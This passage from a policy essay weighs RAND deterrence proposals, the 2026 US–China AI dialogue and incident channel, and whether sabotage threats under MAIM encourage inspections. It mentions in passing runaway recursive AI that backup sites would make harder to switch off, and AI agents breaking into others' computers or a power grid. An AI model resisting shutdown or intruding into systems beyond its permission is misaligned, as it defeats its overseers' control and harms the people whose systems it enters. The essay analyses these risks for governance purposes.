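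Mazarr's plan would improve the rival's incentives more than the company's, because a state that doesn't fear sudden defeat has less reason to attack. That depends on gradual progress. If Anthropic's acceleration is at the top of METR's range, a rival could fall far behind within a year, and a promise not to attack would then be very hard to keep. Parts of the plan also conflict. Mazarr suggests hiding some AI infrastructure to protect it, but hidden data centres can't reassure a rival.

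The AGI Rideout strategy goes further in accepting the race. Frelinger and Mueller describe it as a way to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win or slow the race. The United States would make the AI industry more resilient and develop defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Its leaders could then wait more safely in a crisis, much as nuclear powers can if their forces would survive a first strike.

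Companies would need backup computing, spare parts and a way to continue elsewhere after an attack. They might pay for some of this themselves. In the two-threshold example, an independent second site would cut the chance of losing the project from 0.4 to 0.16 and raise the company's expected gain from 40 to 76. A company that doubted the threat would pay for much less, so the government might have to subsidise the rest.

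Neither RAND proposal would stop a recursion, and backup sites would probably make a runaway system harder to switch off, even for its own developer. The proposals therefore suit someone who mainly fears war between AI powers, but guarding against a loss of control of AI would require a separate way to restrain the companies.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have started to talk about AI, but their talks have covered much less than any of these proposals would require. China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue.

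At a summit in Washington later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold another exchange on AI's risks and benefits in November. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

It isn't confirmed that the November exchange took place. United Daily News reported that both governments had set it for 27 November, and on the 24th a Caixin article still described it as upcoming. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). VOA reported that Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation"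 at the summit. He also said minimal safeguards would be a good thing, but that he and Xi hadn't discussed what those would be, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

Bessent later said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. No written statement includes that agreement, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted. The agreement also applies only to how armed forces use AI, so it does not restrict the companies' research.

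The US-China AI talks expected in November would address corporate projects only indirectly. Bessent expected them to cover how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He had earlier mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported. In a commentary republished as Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese media account Yuyuan Tantian expected the two sides to discuss which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control, how quickly each side must report it and what happens if one doesn't. Agreement on these topics would not limit a training run or forbid a recursion.

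Still, the incident channel could help with the problem of blame. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington could quickly say that it hadn't ordered an attack, but only if it knew about the break-in. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would also have to agree on when to tell each other. As of mid-November, they hadn't said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

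Writing in Caixin, Gilad Abiri argued that the next topic for the talks should be what developers must do before releasing a system. That would involve companies more directly, but it would not cover a recursion on models a company never releases. A broader deal looks remote. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

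### Whether threats open the doors

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make states more willing to accept inspections. This reasoning holds for a company with nothing to hide. Suppose a nervous rival has a 40 percent chance of mistaking the company's ordinary project for a recursion, and an attack has a 50 percent chance of success. The company then has a 20 percent risk of losing the project. Inspections might cut the chance of a mistake to 5 percent but reveal enough to raise the rival's success rate to 80 percent. The risk would still fall to 4 percent. In the two-threshold example, losing the project would leave the company 150 worse off, so inspection is worth 24 to it. The company should accept inspection if its secrets are worth less than that.

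A company that is running a recursion, by contrast, would refuse inspectors. If the rival has an 80 percent chance of noticing the recursion from outside, the company's risk of sabotage is 40 percent, and inspectors who are certain to notice would raise it to 80 percent. The threat therefore encourages innocent companies to admit inspectors and guilty ones to refuse, which makes a refusal stronger evidence of a recursion.

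Inspection works only if the rival stops attacking companies that pass. If the rival still attacked 40 percent of them, inspection would raise an innocent company's risk from 20 to 32 percent, because the rival would know more about the site.

The nuclear record suggests that a threat is more useful before anyone carries it out. In December 2003, nine months after the invasion of Iraq, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and it admitted inspectors. Historians disagree about how much the invasion mattered, since Libya also wanted relief from sanctions. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the agency's inspectors left the country.

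That is awkward for MAIM, because its escalation ladder starts with espionage and covert sabotage that states are expected to carry out. A company that has just found a foreign saboteur in its network is unlikely to invite inspectors from the same country, and its government would probably support the refusal. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues also expect each side to watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia", which would be unlikely to make either side more open.

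The current, modest dialogue grew out of trade talks at a time when AI agents had been breaking into other people's computers. Neither government is publicly known to have threatened to sabotage the other's AI companies to bring it about. A defender of MAIM could answer that this is why the two sides have agreed to so little. But if the governments want inspections, an explicit promise not to sabotage a project that passes would probably do more to win over companies than a threat would. Neither government has included such a promise in the topics it has announced.
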